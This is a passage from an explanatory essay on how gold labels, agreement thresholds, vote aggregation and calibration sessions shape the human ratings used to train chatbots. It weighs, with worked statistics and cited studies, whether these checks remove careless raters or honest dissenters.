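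The cause of the shift is somewhat uncertain. Only 17 to 37 workers per version passed the training, and the versions differed somewhat in the share of "Off Topic" answers. Workers inclined to answer "Not Matching" would have passed more easily when that was usually correct, so selection may account for part of the apparent learning. Some workers may also have done earlier versions of the task, in which about 80% of results matched. Still, the direction of the shift is consistent across all five versions, and every training answer came from an expert.

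Ratings of chatbots could plausibly shift in the same way. If refusal is the right answer for nearly all the visible gold items about crime, raters may start to favour refusals on unchecked items. Le and colleagues did not study preferences, so the size of any shift is unknown.

### Facts can overrule the gold, but values often can't

Le and colleagues used the answers of the retailer's experts as gold, and Khan's team uses those of doctors, administrators and its most senior annotator. A recording counts as gold once trusted people have written all three of its annotations: the transcript, the translation and the extracted facts. The system saves a fixed copy of their answers when the recording enters someone's batch, so later corrections don't change scores the team has already issued.

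Khan prefers gold labels to agreement among annotators, which misses any mistake that all three annotators share. Gold labels expose such a mistake only if the doctor who wrote the answer key heard the recording correctly. But if an annotator insists that the caller said "measles" and the key has "malaria", someone can replay the recording, which is independent of the key and can show that the key is wrong.

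Even here the pass mark is a matter of judgment. Khan's team set it at 85% for transcription and 90% for translation and fact extraction, figures Khan calls "educated guesses". A rater who is right 75% of the time would pass the 20-item test above with probability 0.23 if the pass mark were 85% and 0.09 if it were 90%, so a small change in the guess can more than halve the number of such raters who stay. The team can adjust its pass marks, but it never applies a new one to old scores.

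Value judgments often can't be checked against anything like a recording. If guidelines allow an inoffensive joke about gay people, a gold label can record that decision accurately, and a rater can misread it. But if she understands the decision and thinks it is wrong, there may be no further fact about the joke that settles who is right. A mismatch then shows only that she departed from the standard. OpenAI and Meta accepted this limit when they screened raters for InstructGPT and Llama 2 against their own staff's answers.

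Gold labels can also come from language models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, built a benchmark of 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages, on subjects such as migration, religion and gender equality. It tests how well language models judge whether an answer expresses appropriate values. They had native speakers label the data and checked the speakers' work against gold labels generated by language models.

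Three models, Qwen3-Plus, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, first judged every pair. For each language and subject, the team selected 50 pairs, including 10 "anchors" that all three models had called inappropriate. After the native speakers had finished, the team considered their work in a language satisfactory if they had also called more than 95% of its anchors inappropriate. A language with all seven subjects has 70 anchors, so its speakers could differ from the models on at most three.

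The anchors are probably easier than most items. The team had used uncensored models to write a deliberately risky answer to each question, and a speaker who approves of many such answers may not be reading them. Three models from different companies are also less likely to all make the same random mistake than one model is to make it. But they may share an outlook. Chen and colleagues cite surveys which found that language models tend to reflect Western cultural values, and the team used such models to set the test for speakers of Urdu, Thai and Arabic.

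Besides screening for hatred and incitement, the guidelines also failed an answer if its stance wavered on a "consensus" issue, or if it ignored other mainstream views on a "pluralism" issue without good reason. People can disagree about which issues count as consensus. In the Spanish data, for example, annotators treated reproductive rights as settled and did not require opposing views. To show why common criteria were needed, Chen and colleagues had a language model play people from ten countries or regions. The simulated Germans and Russians agreed on fewer than 70% of 500 items. Simulated people are weak evidence about real ones, but the exercise suggests that the team expected honest raters to differ.

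The correct answer to every anchor was "inappropriate", so a speaker who gave everything that label would have passed with a perfect score. A later check also favoured "inappropriate", because it covered only answers that people had labelled appropriate. Five language models reviewed these answers, and if at least four flagged one, the team sent the item back to the annotators with the models' comments. People still had some say over the result, since two native speakers labelled each item and the team brought in a third when they differed.

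About 65% of the answers in the finished benchmark are labeled "inappropriate", a share calculated from the published accuracy figures. This does not show that the checks pushed raters toward that label, because the risky answers would have produced many such labels anyway, and a single failed checkpoint was enough to fail an answer. To measure the effect of the checks, the team would need to compare these labels with labels from speakers who worked without anchors or review.

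### Why developers want gold, and whether clearer gold helps

Without known answers, a developer has trouble telling a careless rater from one with unusual preferences. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) make this point about preference data in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. Two attentive people may prefer different responses, so a surprising answer doesn't show how much effort the rater made. The developer can't judge a rater by how the model turns out either, because the model trains on a mixture of data from many people and from other models.

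Their remedy, part of a wider economic model of how to pay raters, is to use only gold items whose answers are highly certain and which look like ordinary work. A simple version of their model explains why certainty matters. Suppose a rater pays attention to a share θ of the items and guesses between two responses on the rest. Then

P(match) = θ · c + (1 − θ) / 2

where c is the probability that an attentive rater gives the gold answer. On a clear item with c = 0.95, full attention produces a match 95% of the time and guessing produces one 50% of the time. On a contested item with c = 0.7, the figures are 70% and 50%, which are much harder to tell apart. A fully attentive rater who took the 20-item test with only such contested items would fail it about 76% of the time. Contested gold is therefore a poor test of effort, even for a developer with no interest in what raters think.

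Liu and colleagues used a reward model to help select clear items from preference data, then tried them on people recruited through the research platform Prolific. These items revealed raters' behaviour better than instructed manipulation checks, which are survey items that test whether people are reading by telling them which answer to give.

In the earlier example, restricting gold to clear items would solve the problem completely, as long as the dissenters also find the "clear" answers clear. They reject one rule and otherwise read carefully, so if no gold item depends on that rule, they pass as often as everyone else. They remain half of the pool, and the contested items keep their even split of labels. If the dissenters don't find the gold answers clear, the model counts their disagreement as inattention, because it cannot represent a rater who reads every item and disagrees with a few.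 With c = 0.95, a rater who matches gold on 75% of items would appear to have paid attention to only 56% of them.

Gold-label checks therefore depend heavily on who decides which items are clear. Chen and colleagues' anchors meet a strict version of the clarity requirement, since three models agreed on every one, but they are still value judgments. A reward model has a similar weakness, because it learns what is clear from earlier raters. In the example with dissenters, 89% of the labels on the contested items agreed with the gold after three rounds of selection. A reward model trained on those labels would treat the contested items as fairly clear, and a developer might then use them as gold for the next group of raters. To avoid this, the developer would have to check which items are clear with people it had not selected for agreement, including some who dislike its guidelines.

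Clear answers also don't prevent the effect that Le and colleagues found, since their training questions had expert answers and the mix of answers still shifted workers' labels. A balanced set would reduce that shift. Hiding the answers would remove any part of it caused by feedback, although a hidden test in which one answer dominates would still favour raters who lean toward that answer. Showing raters the gold answers can also affect how they label other items. A rater who reads that a response was acceptable "because it gives only general information about crime" can apply that reason to borderline cases that the developer kept out of the gold set. This seems likely, but none of these experiments tested it.

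Gold items with obvious answers are also a weaker test of skill. They will catch people who click at random, and probably some who can't follow the instructions at all, but a rater can get them all right and still misapply the guidelines to difficult cases. A developer that wants its rules applied to difficult cases has to test raters on those too. If it removes the raters who fail, it will again lose raters who disagreed along with those who misunderstood.

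## What do agreement thresholds keep, and what do they discard?

Without gold labels, developers and vendors usually measure how much raters agree with one another, set a threshold, and decide what to do with the raters or items that fall below it. Whether this removes carelessness or dissent depends on how they measure agreement and what they do with those raters or items.

### Four measures of agreement

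Percentage agreement is the share of items that raters label the same way. It makes raters look better than they are when one label is very common. Suppose two raters check 100 chatbot responses for unsafe content, each flags 20, and they give the same label to 80. Their agreement is 80%, but 70 of those 80 are responses that neither flagged. They flagged only 10 responses in common, and each flagged 10 that the other passed.

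Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for chance. It takes the rate at which each rater uses each label and works out how often they would agree if they applied the labels at those rates without reading anything. Here, both would flag a response 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both would pass it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.68. Then

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

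A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater had flagged 50 responses and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. The earlier comparison of OpenAI's two summary projects used the same formula, but with chance agreement calculated as if raters chose every option equally often. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) warns that this simpler version does not account for imbalanced labels.

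Kappa can also be very low when raw agreement is high, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. If two raters each flag five of 100 responses but have only one flagged response in common, they agree on 92 responses, yet kappa is only 0.16. A developer looking for unsafe content would want to know that the raters' flags overlap so little.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each item, it takes the share of pairs of raters who agree:

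P_i = Σ n_ij (n_ij − 1) / (m (m − 1)), summed over the labels j

where m is the number of raters per item and n_ij is the number who gave item i the label j. Three raters make three pairs, so P_i is 1 if all three agree, 1/3 if they split two to one, and 0 if they choose three different labels. The average over all items is the observed agreement, and chance agreement comes from how common each label is overall.

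Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha allows for missing ratings, which is useful because vendors rarely have every rater label every item. It can also treat scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. For the two raters above, alpha is 0.378, slightly higher than kappa. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) explains that alpha includes a correction for small samples, which matters less as the number of items grows.

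### The same raters can pass one threshold and fail another

Labelbox's *Inside the data factory* (2024) describes how one vendor uses these measures. It treats percentage agreement above 75–80% as generally good. It calls an alpha of 0.80 or more satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 moderate, and anything lower poor. The two raters in the example would pass on percentage agreement but fail badly on alpha. James notes that researchers dispute fixed cut-offs like these, and that some would prefer to compare a score with the score from a repeat of the same task.

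Ratings of chatbots usually fall short of an alpha of 0.67. When raters choose between two responses and each response wins about half the time, that alpha corresponds to roughly 84% raw agreement. None of the six developer projects described earlier reported overall agreement that high. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses, and alpha was 0.25. A developer that applied Labelbox's bands strictly would therefore have to reject most preference data of the kind used to train chatbots.

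Labelbox calls agreement "precision" and a match with the correct answer "accuracy". It attributes low precision mostly to poor instructions, training or project management. It reasons that instructions express the customer's point of view, so raters who follow them should give similar answers. Where there is no clear right answer, it says, "the model creator is the ultimate judge". This makes sense for a customer who wants its own policy applied, but Labelbox also asks for high precision when a customer is collecting human preferences. Honest differences in preference would then look like a fault in the process.

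In an article promoting its service, Labelbox suggests creating the correct answers for preference tasks by taking the raters' consensus and having highly trusted people verify it. A rater's accuracy score then partly measures agreement with earlier raters. Labelbox combines accuracy, consistency and other factors into a "trust score" for each rater, and may give critical or complex tasks to those with high scores. Raters with unusual views could therefore see less of the contested material even if nobody dismisses them. The article does not report how often this happens.

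Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) argue in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* that a low agreement score may mean that the task is subjective, that the guidelines don't suit it, or that the raters lack the right qualifications. They recommend repeating the whole collection at another time or with other raters to see whether the results hold, although this is expensive.

### What happens when raters split

When raters disagree, a developer can take the majority vote, have another person decide (adjudication), or drop the item. Each method changes the mix of labels by a different amount.

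Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of responses like the earlier break-in pair. On every pair, 70% of raters would choose B, the general answer, and 30% would choose A, the refusal. The developer draws raters at random for each pair. On average, it ends up with these labels:

| How the developer settles disagreement | Pairs kept | Final labels for B |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per pair, so no disagreement arises | 1,000 | 70% |
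| Majority of three raters | 1,000 | 78% |
| Two raters, with a third from the same pool deciding splits | 1,000 | 78% |
| Two raters, with a reviewer who always follows the guidelines (B) deciding splits | 1,000 | 91% |
| Three raters, keeping only unanimous pairs | 370 | 93% |

Requiring unanimity cuts the share of labels favoring A from 30% to 7%. This cleans the data if the raters who choose A are making mistakes, but underrepresents their view if they actually disagree with the majority. A reward model trained on the unanimous pairs would score B about 2.5 points above A, compared with 0.85 for unfiltered labels.

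Labelbox's review process resembles the one with a guideline-following reviewer. Two people label an item independently, software compares their answers, and an expert settles any difference, sometimes returning the task with feedback. The expert sees only the items the raters disagree on, so an error both raters make stays in the data unless a spot check catches it.

Recent benchmarks have filtered their data strictly. *Omni-Reward* first discarded 23% of its samples because the written criteria for judging them were invalid, then dropped 15% because of conflicting preferences. All three raters were doctoral students in computer science, and a more varied group might have disagreed more often.

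The unanimity rule for *BenchPreS* removed only 5.7% of its candidates. The team had probably already removed most of the contested material when it cut its list of writing situations from 49 to 39, partly by leaving out those where judgments could vary with relationships or culture, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner. The three raters were also co-authors of the paper, although they worked independently and came from different age groups and cultural backgrounds. The team says it restricts the benchmark to clear cases. A good score is therefore evidence that a chatbot can judge what belongs in a letter to a tax official, but the benchmark doesn't test contested cases such as a message to an ex-partner.

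### Giving some raters more weight

Majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's accuracy without gold labels and weights the votes accordingly. It works in a loop:

1. Guess the correct label of each item from the votes. If two of three raters chose B, start with a 67% probability that B is correct.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth. Estimate how often each rater says A when B is correct and B when A is correct, and how common each label is overall.
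3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the probability that label k is correct is proportional to

π_k × θ_1(k, v_1) × θ_2(k, v_2) × …

where π_k is how common label k is, v_1 is the first rater's vote, and θ_1(k, v_1) is the probability that she votes that way when k is correct. Suppose A and B are equally common, one rater is 90% accurate, and two others are 60% accurate. The accurate rater chooses B and the other two choose A. The odds in favour of B are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6), or 4 to 1. B lost the vote two to one but has an 80% chance of being correct.

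The developer has to pay for several ratings per item, and each rater must label enough items for the estimates to be stable. The method also assumes that every item has one correct label and that, given this label, raters make mistakes independently. Neither assumption holds if a group of raters shares its own standard. Suppose 60% of raters accept the rule about break-ins and 40% reject it. The method can't represent two legitimate answers, so it will tend to treat the majority's answer as correct and estimate that the minority is inaccurate, whichever side the majority takes.

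The method estimates one set of error rates for each rater across all subjects, so a rater who dissents on one subject gets less weight on the others too. Someone who rejects the rule about crime would have less influence on medical questions, even if she were the best judge of them in the pool.

### Same score, different reasons

Tom and Ana each label a large set of responses as acceptable or unacceptable. The other raters all follow the guidelines, so the majority label is always the guideline answer. Tom pays uneven attention and has a 20% chance of mislabeling any response. Ana reads every response carefully, but she labels general information about crime unacceptable even though the guidelines allow it, and a fifth of the responses contain such information. Both match the majority 80% of the time, so a threshold of 85% removes them both and a threshold of 75% keeps them both.

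Giving raters some items twice can distinguish Tom from Ana. Ana always repeats her answer, while Tom repeats his only if he is right both times or wrong both times, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Ten repeated items would usually be enough, because Tom has only about a 2% chance of matching himself on all ten.

Real raters with settled views are less consistent than Ana. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), the six people who had rated the most images rated a random sample of them again five months later. Their earlier and later ratings correlated at 0.788, compared with about 0.67 between different people. Some of the difference between people was therefore stable, but even these experienced raters changed some answers. A developer that demanded near-perfect self-consistency would lose careful raters as well as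 careless ones, particularly on difficult items.

High self-consistency doesn't show that a rater is careful, either. Someone who has misread a rule can keep making the same mistake, and someone who always clicks on the left-hand response will be perfectly consistent unless the vendor swaps the order. Measuring self-consistency also requires repeating items, so the vendor has to pay for answers that add no new items to the dataset. If it repeats an item too soon, the rater may remember her answer, and if it waits too long, her views or the guidelines may have changed. Many datasets contain no repeats, so *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which proposes a statistical model of labelling errors, had to leave out variation within a person.

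Raters can also check their own work. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had people judge whether one sentence follows from another and explain each label, then review their own and their peers' labels and explanations. Self-review identified errors in 37.6% of the 500 items, while peer review rejected 51.6%. Peers apparently counted some labels as errors that the original raters would have defended. Self-review can catch slips that repetition would miss, but it requires written explanations and a second round of work. It also depends on candour, because a rater who fears a penalty may defend a mistake or abandon a view she still holds.

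### Do raters who disagree pay less attention?

If disagreement came mostly from carelessness, raters who disagreed should show signs of careless reading. De Langis and colleagues looked for such signs in 300 people recruited through Prolific, using their 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The text was blurry except where the participant held the mouse, so the researchers could record what people read, in what order and for how long.

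Participants who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something, which suggests that care helps. But those who disagreed were more likely to have moved back and forth between the two responses, and they read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315) while covering about the same share of the words (57% against 58%). This looks more like difficulty deciding than carelessness. De Langis and colleagues suggest using reading behaviour to help separate the causes of disagreement, for instance by flagging abnormally fast readers.

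These are associations, so they don't show that rereading produces agreement. A pair with two equally good responses might cause both hesitation and disagreement, however careful the rater. The participants all had approval ratings of at least 95% on the platform, so few of them may have been careless. They also often skipped the ends of responses, especially the ones they rejected, so two raters could agree because neither had reached a paragraph that would have changed their minds.

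Evidence from hate speech labels points more strongly to differences in judgment. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses HateXplain, a dataset in which raters labelled posts and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Most pairs of raters who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. They seem to have noticed the same content but applied different thresholds for calling it hateful. The evidence is weaker for posts with an obvious slur, since even an inattentive rater would probably highlight the slur.

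In a 2015 essay cited in *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021), Aroyo and Welty called the idea of "one truth" in crowdsourced answers a myth and argued that disagreement can be a valuable signal. Later work supports part of this. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, cited in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), found that disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings. A developer therefore can't count on extra raters to settle every item. But persistence alone doesn't show that the minority has a reasonable view, because a confusing instruction would mislead new raters too.

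### Whose labels lose the vote?

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well majority labels represent individual raters by calculating kappa between each rater and the majority label in datasets on hate speech, sentiment and emotion. For "disgust", 27 of the 82 raters scored below 0.3. For sentiment, about a third of the 1,481 raters had very low agreement with the majority.

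Some of these raters may have been careless, as Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge. Disgust is also probably a rare label, which can lower kappa even when raw agreement is high. Carelessness is a less obvious explanation for differences between social groups. In the sentiment data, White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). This gap is small compared with the spread within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26, so a rater's race is a poor guide to how often she will disagree with the majority. The result is also only suggestive, because the researchers tested gender and political affiliation too and found no significant differences.

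Agreement thresholds can disfavor a minority standard even when the rater is a language model. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a model can replace human raters, simulated two groups of people with different standards. A model that followed the larger group's standard passed at high rates, while one that followed the smaller group's standard rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. The paper recommends variants of the test for researchers who want a model to represent each group.

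A developer can raise agreement without removing raters, as the *Safe RLHF* team did by asking about helpfulness and safety separately. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, therefore goes too far when it argues that a high agreement score requires a developer to eliminate divergent raters or labels. But clearer questions can only reduce disagreement that comes from unclear questions, and a developer that insists on a high score for a contested question will be tempted to change the raters instead.

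### Keeping disagreement in the data

The simplest alternative to filtering is to keep the distribution of labels. The developer records that 70% of raters chose B and 30% chose A, without declaring B correct, and can then compare a model's predictions with that split. *What Majority Labels Hide* describes shared research tasks that do this with measures such as the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences for each label. A model that predicts 90% for B and 10% for A would get full marks if scored only on the majority answer, but its distance from the 70–30 split is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

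A reliable distribution requires many ratings per item. With three raters, the recorded share choosing a given option can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. With ten, the estimate of a true 70% share still has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The money for extra ratings could instead pay for ratings of new items, which Stiennon and colleagues preferred. A distribution also doesn't separate careless raters from dissenters, or show whether the same people are in the minority each time.

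That requires the developer to keep each rater's labels separate. Prabhakaran and colleagues urge dataset developers to release these labels, preferably anonymously, and to add information about raters' backgrounds where they can do so responsibly. Researchers can then train a rater-level model, which predicts how a particular person would label an item. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) surveys such methods, including some that group raters by how often they agree with each other.

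In principle, rater-level models can partly replace repeated items. Tom's mistakes are random, so no model could predict his labels correctly more than about 80% of the time, but Ana's labels become predictable once a model has learned how she treats crime. That requires enough examples, though. Raters in the sentiment dataset labelled an average of 40 items each, and if Ana had done the same, the model would have only eight responses about crime to learn from. Its predictions also wouldn't show whether she had rejected the rule or misread it.

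*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses rater-level models to let a developer choose whose judgment counts. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with a certain mix of backgrounds. The system samples matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would judge a new item, and combines the predictions. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median verdict, which limits the influence of any one unusual jury.

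Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries for detecting toxic comments. Their system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on the toxicity scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everyone. Across 16 juries, an average of 13.6% of verdicts changed between toxic and non-toxic. These changes tended to be on more divisive comments, where pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for comments whose verdict stayed the same.

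These results show that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. With this method, a person decides whose standard to use, instead of an automatic majority vote. That person can explain the choice, but can also deliberately leave a group out. Gordon and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the composition of juries. The system also needs information about raters' identities, some of it as private as sexual orientation, and its predictions can misrepresent the people it imitates. It doesn't separate error from dissent either, so a careless rater in the dataset can end up on a jury.

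In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) tried to catch careless work without penalising disagreement. Their benchmark contains 300 short scenes in which someone speaks indirectly. For each scene, three students chose the speaker's main emotion from eight options. In one scene, a person whose sibling keeps skipping their turn to cook says, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again". One student chose sadness, another surprise and the third joy.

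The team checked each student's own work for signs of carelessness. It flagged answers that took under 3 seconds or over 10 minutes, and answers that contradicted themselves, such as joy paired with a very unpleasant mood. It also looked for anyone who had chosen the same emotion in more than 80% of scenes. The checks flagged 2.6% of the 900 annotations, and the team excluded nobody. Fleiss' kappa was lowest, at 0.06, for scenes in which the speaker changed the subject, and highest, at 0.25, for sarcasm. Under the team's rules, a low kappa was not in itself evidence of poor work. The scenes with the most disagreement were meant to go to an expert, who would decide whether someone had misread the scene or it was truly ambiguous.

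The rule avoids treating every disagreement as a mistake, but the checks only catch carelessness that shows in the data. Tom would pass if he worked at a normal speed and didn't contradict himself. The method also relies on the expert's judgment, and the paper is unclear about how many scenes the expert reviewed. It reports 94 scenes with three different answers, all of which should have gone to review, but only 47 reviewed scenes. The team still assigned each scene one correct answer for scoring models, but it also released all the individual labels.

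Chun and colleagues argue that the students' disagreement was systematic. In 38 of the 94 three-way splits, the students agreed on whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant, and in 34 of these they all called it unpleasant. But most of the scenes are about awkward or hostile exchanges. If 70% of all ratings were unpleasant, three unrelated ratings would all be unpleasant 34% of the time, close to the 36% observed. The team also found that conflicting answers were often similar emotions, but this happened 31.4% of the time, barely more than the 28.6% expected by chance. The scenes may well be ambiguous, but these figures are weak evidence of that. The students also had no practice round with feedback, so some may have understood "surprise" or "anticipation" differently, which a calibration session might have revealed.

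## What do training and calibration sessions teach raters?

A calibration session might have shown whether the students who labelled the *CEI* scenes meant the same thing by "surprise". It might also have led them to a shared reading that none of them would have reached alone. AI developers and vendors publish little about what happens in these sessions. Essay examiners, employers and social scientists have trained people to judge consistently for much longer, and have argued at length about what the training does.

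### A session from start to finish

Suppose six raters are about to compare chatbot responses under guidelines like Surge's, which allow general information about crime but no help with committing one. A full session would have five steps:

1. Each rater judges the same 20 pairs of responses alone.
2. The trainer compares the answers with a reference, usually labels from the developer or from experienced raters.
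3. The group discusses the pairs on which raters differed from the reference or from one another.
4. Raters revise their answers, and the trainer may revise the guidelines.
5. Each rater judges 20 new pairs alone. If agreement is high enough, the real work starts. If not, the group goes back to step 2 with the new pairs.

The answers from the first step are the only record of what raters thought before anyone influenced them, so a developer that discards them can't find out later what the session changed. The re-test needs new pairs because raters can remember the answers to the old ones.

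In practice, developers often spread these steps out or skip some. For some comparisons, raters in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project saw the researchers' choice and reasoning right after making their own choice. InstructGPT's raters could ask questions in a shared chat room throughout the project.

### Three raters change the same answer

In the discussion, three raters switch from the refusal to the general answer on the pair about how people break into office buildings, and the session's records show the same correction for each. Marta had missed the difference between "how do people" and "how do I", and now understands the rule. Joel doesn't understand the rule, but he has noticed that the trainer usually likes the more informative response. Dana still thinks the guidelines call for a refusal, but she switched because a senior colleague sounded very sure and she didn't want to hold up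 the meeting.

A re-test can tell them apart if it includes both questions the rule covers and questions it doesn't. Each pair below again contains a refusal and a general answer.

| Rater | "How do people pick locks?" | "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" |
|---|---|---|
| Marta, who learned the rule | General answer (correct) | Refusal (correct) |
| Joel, who learned the trainer's taste | General answer (correct) | General answer (wrong) |
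| Dana, who gave way | Refusal (wrong) | Refusal (correct) |

With ten questions of each type, Marta scores 20 and the other two score 10 each, so the trainer has to look at which questions they missed as well as the total. But if 18 of the 20 questions are of the first type, Joel scores 90% and probably passes without having learned the rule.

Dana might also choose the general answer on the re-test if she expects her colleague to see the results. A trainer who wants to know what she really thinks has to ask her privately and make clear that her reply won't count against her. Marta's perfect score shows only that she can apply the rule, and she may still think it is a bad one.

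### Essay markers and the luck of the reader

Examiners had to deal with personal standards decades before AI developers did. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), many judges graded the same set of student papers. The study, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, aimed to find out why judges of college applicants' writing disagreed and so help them agree more closely. More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual judges.

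A simple model shows why an examiner would find this alarming:

grade = merit as readers in general see it + this reader's own preferences + random error

Suppose the judgement readers share accounts for 40% of the variance in grades, their personal preferences for 35%, and random error for 25%. These shares are invented, but they fit the finding. Two readers have only the first part in common, so their grades correlate at 0.40. If every reader became perfectly careful, the random error would vanish and the correlation would rise to 40/75, or 0.53. If training removed the personal preferences but not the random error, it would rise to 40/65, or 0.62. On these figures, an examiner gains more agreement by standardising readers' taste than by making them careful.

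Examiners call such training "norming". ETS brought together readers with very different backgrounds, trained them on sample papers it had already scored, and then paid them to score hundreds of papers by overall impression. This method made it possible to score large numbers of essays reliably. Some writing teachers complained that readers learned to recognise a 3 or a 6 without having to explain the score or admit that they might have a different idea of good writing. The readers' agreement did not show that the scores measured writing ability.

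An examiner can also get reliable grades by leaving readers as they are and averaging several of them. If two single readers correlate at r, the averages of two separate panels of k readers correlate at

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.40, averaging the scores of a panel of four gives a reliability of 0.73, better than the 0.62 from norming single readers. It requires four readings per essay, and each reader's preferences still count toward the average. The 1961 finding is therefore a reason to address disagreement, but it doesn't by itself favour norming. Diederich's views were apparently more complicated than his reputation suggests. In *Paul B. Diederich?*, Haswell reviews a collection of his mostly unpublished papers and finds them progressive enough to call for a new interpretation of the 1961 study.

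The best argument for norming essay readers is fairness, since an applicant's grade shouldn't depend on who reads her essay. A chatbot response isn't owed equal treatment, and a reward model trained on many raters' comparisons already averages over their tastes to some extent. A developer that wants to learn what people prefer can therefore do without norming if it has enough raters. But a developer that wants raters to apply a single policy to every case needs norming much as an examiner does.

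### Managers learn a shared scale

Employers had a similar problem with managers who rate their staff. One early remedy, rater error training, warned managers about common distortions, such as giving everyone high marks or letting one good quality influence the whole assessment. The results were inconsistent. According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), Bernardin and Buckley therefore proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981, which gives raters a standard of performance for each quality they rate.

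A trainer teaching managers to rate customer service, for example, explains what the employer means by the term and describes what an employee at each point of the scale would do. The managers then rate sample performances and compare their scores with the reference scores. A manager who had always put friendliness first may learn that the employer cares more about whether the customer's problem gets solved. She can keep her own view of friendliness, but she is expected to leave it out of the score.

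Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated a 1994 meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training is an effective way to improve rating accuracy. Researchers usually measure accuracy by comparing a trainee's scores with experts' scores for the same performance. If the experts overvalue friendliness, a trainee who learns to overvalue it too becomes more accurate by this measure. A meta-analysis of such studies is strong evidence that people can learn a reference standard from training, but it doesn't show whether the standard is a good one. To find that out, an employer would need an outcome the experts didn't define, such as whether customers came back.

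It is also less clear which part of the training improves accuracy. *Rater training*, an experiment that separated the components of training, criticises earlier studies for lacking rigorous control groups, which made it easy for training to look successful. With a carefully designed control group, the experiment found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. So if a vendor's raters do better after a session than before it, some of the improvement may come from the practice alone. The vendor would have to give another group the same practice without the discussion to know what the discussion added.

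Staff appraisal is probably the older field closest to guideline-based rating of chatbots, because an employer is entitled to decide what counts as good service, just as a developer is entitled to decide what its chatbot should do. The comparison doesn't hold when the developer asks raters which response they would like to receive. Raters then have no official definition to learn, and training them on a reference replaces the personal preferences the developer wanted to measure.

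### Rules that coders learn outside the instructions

Social scientists train people called coders to sort answers to open-ended survey questions into categories. When coders agree more after training, researchers usually assume that the coders understand the coding scheme better. Bernts and Hak (1993) questioned this assumption in *Codeertraining*, a Dutch article that looks at what people said during training. They present five extracts from conversations between a researcher and two coders. Some of the agreement seemed to come from practical rules that the coders picked up in conversation, independent of the written instructions. Bernts and Hak conclude that the apparent success of training may be an artifact of the training itself, and they call for stricter controls.

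The same thing could easily happen with chatbot ratings. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to penalise padding. Someone in the session asks whether a closing offer of further help counts, and the trainer says, "Let's say it does." The raters then all penalise closing offers, and their agreement rises. But nobody has established that users find these offers useless, and nobody reading the guidelines could know the rule exists. The developer may then describe the data as ratings under its published criteria, even though thousands of the ratings depended on the trainer's offhand remark.

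A possible control is to give the same guidelines to new raters who did not attend the session. If they agree with one another about padding but not with the trained group, the trained group has probably learned something that isn't in the guidelines. Bernts and Hak's evidence comes from one researcher and two coders, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Discussion also complicates measuring agreement, because it can make raters within a group agree more without making them agree more with raters outside it. Suppose that on every pair in a set, 70% of raters would choose B and 30% would choose A. Two raters working alone agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If raters instead discuss each pair in groups of three until they settle on one answer, agreement within each group is 100%. If each group adopts its majority view, it chooses B 78% of the time, and two separate groups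 agree on about 66% of pairs. If each group adopts the view of its most confident member, and confidence is unrelated to which answer someone prefers, two groups agree only 58% of the time, the same as two raters working alone.

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, the researchers agreed with one another on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them reach better answers, or some of them may have given in to the others. They would have to judge new comparisons separately to show whether they had learned something they could apply again.

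### Discussion can also correct the guidelines

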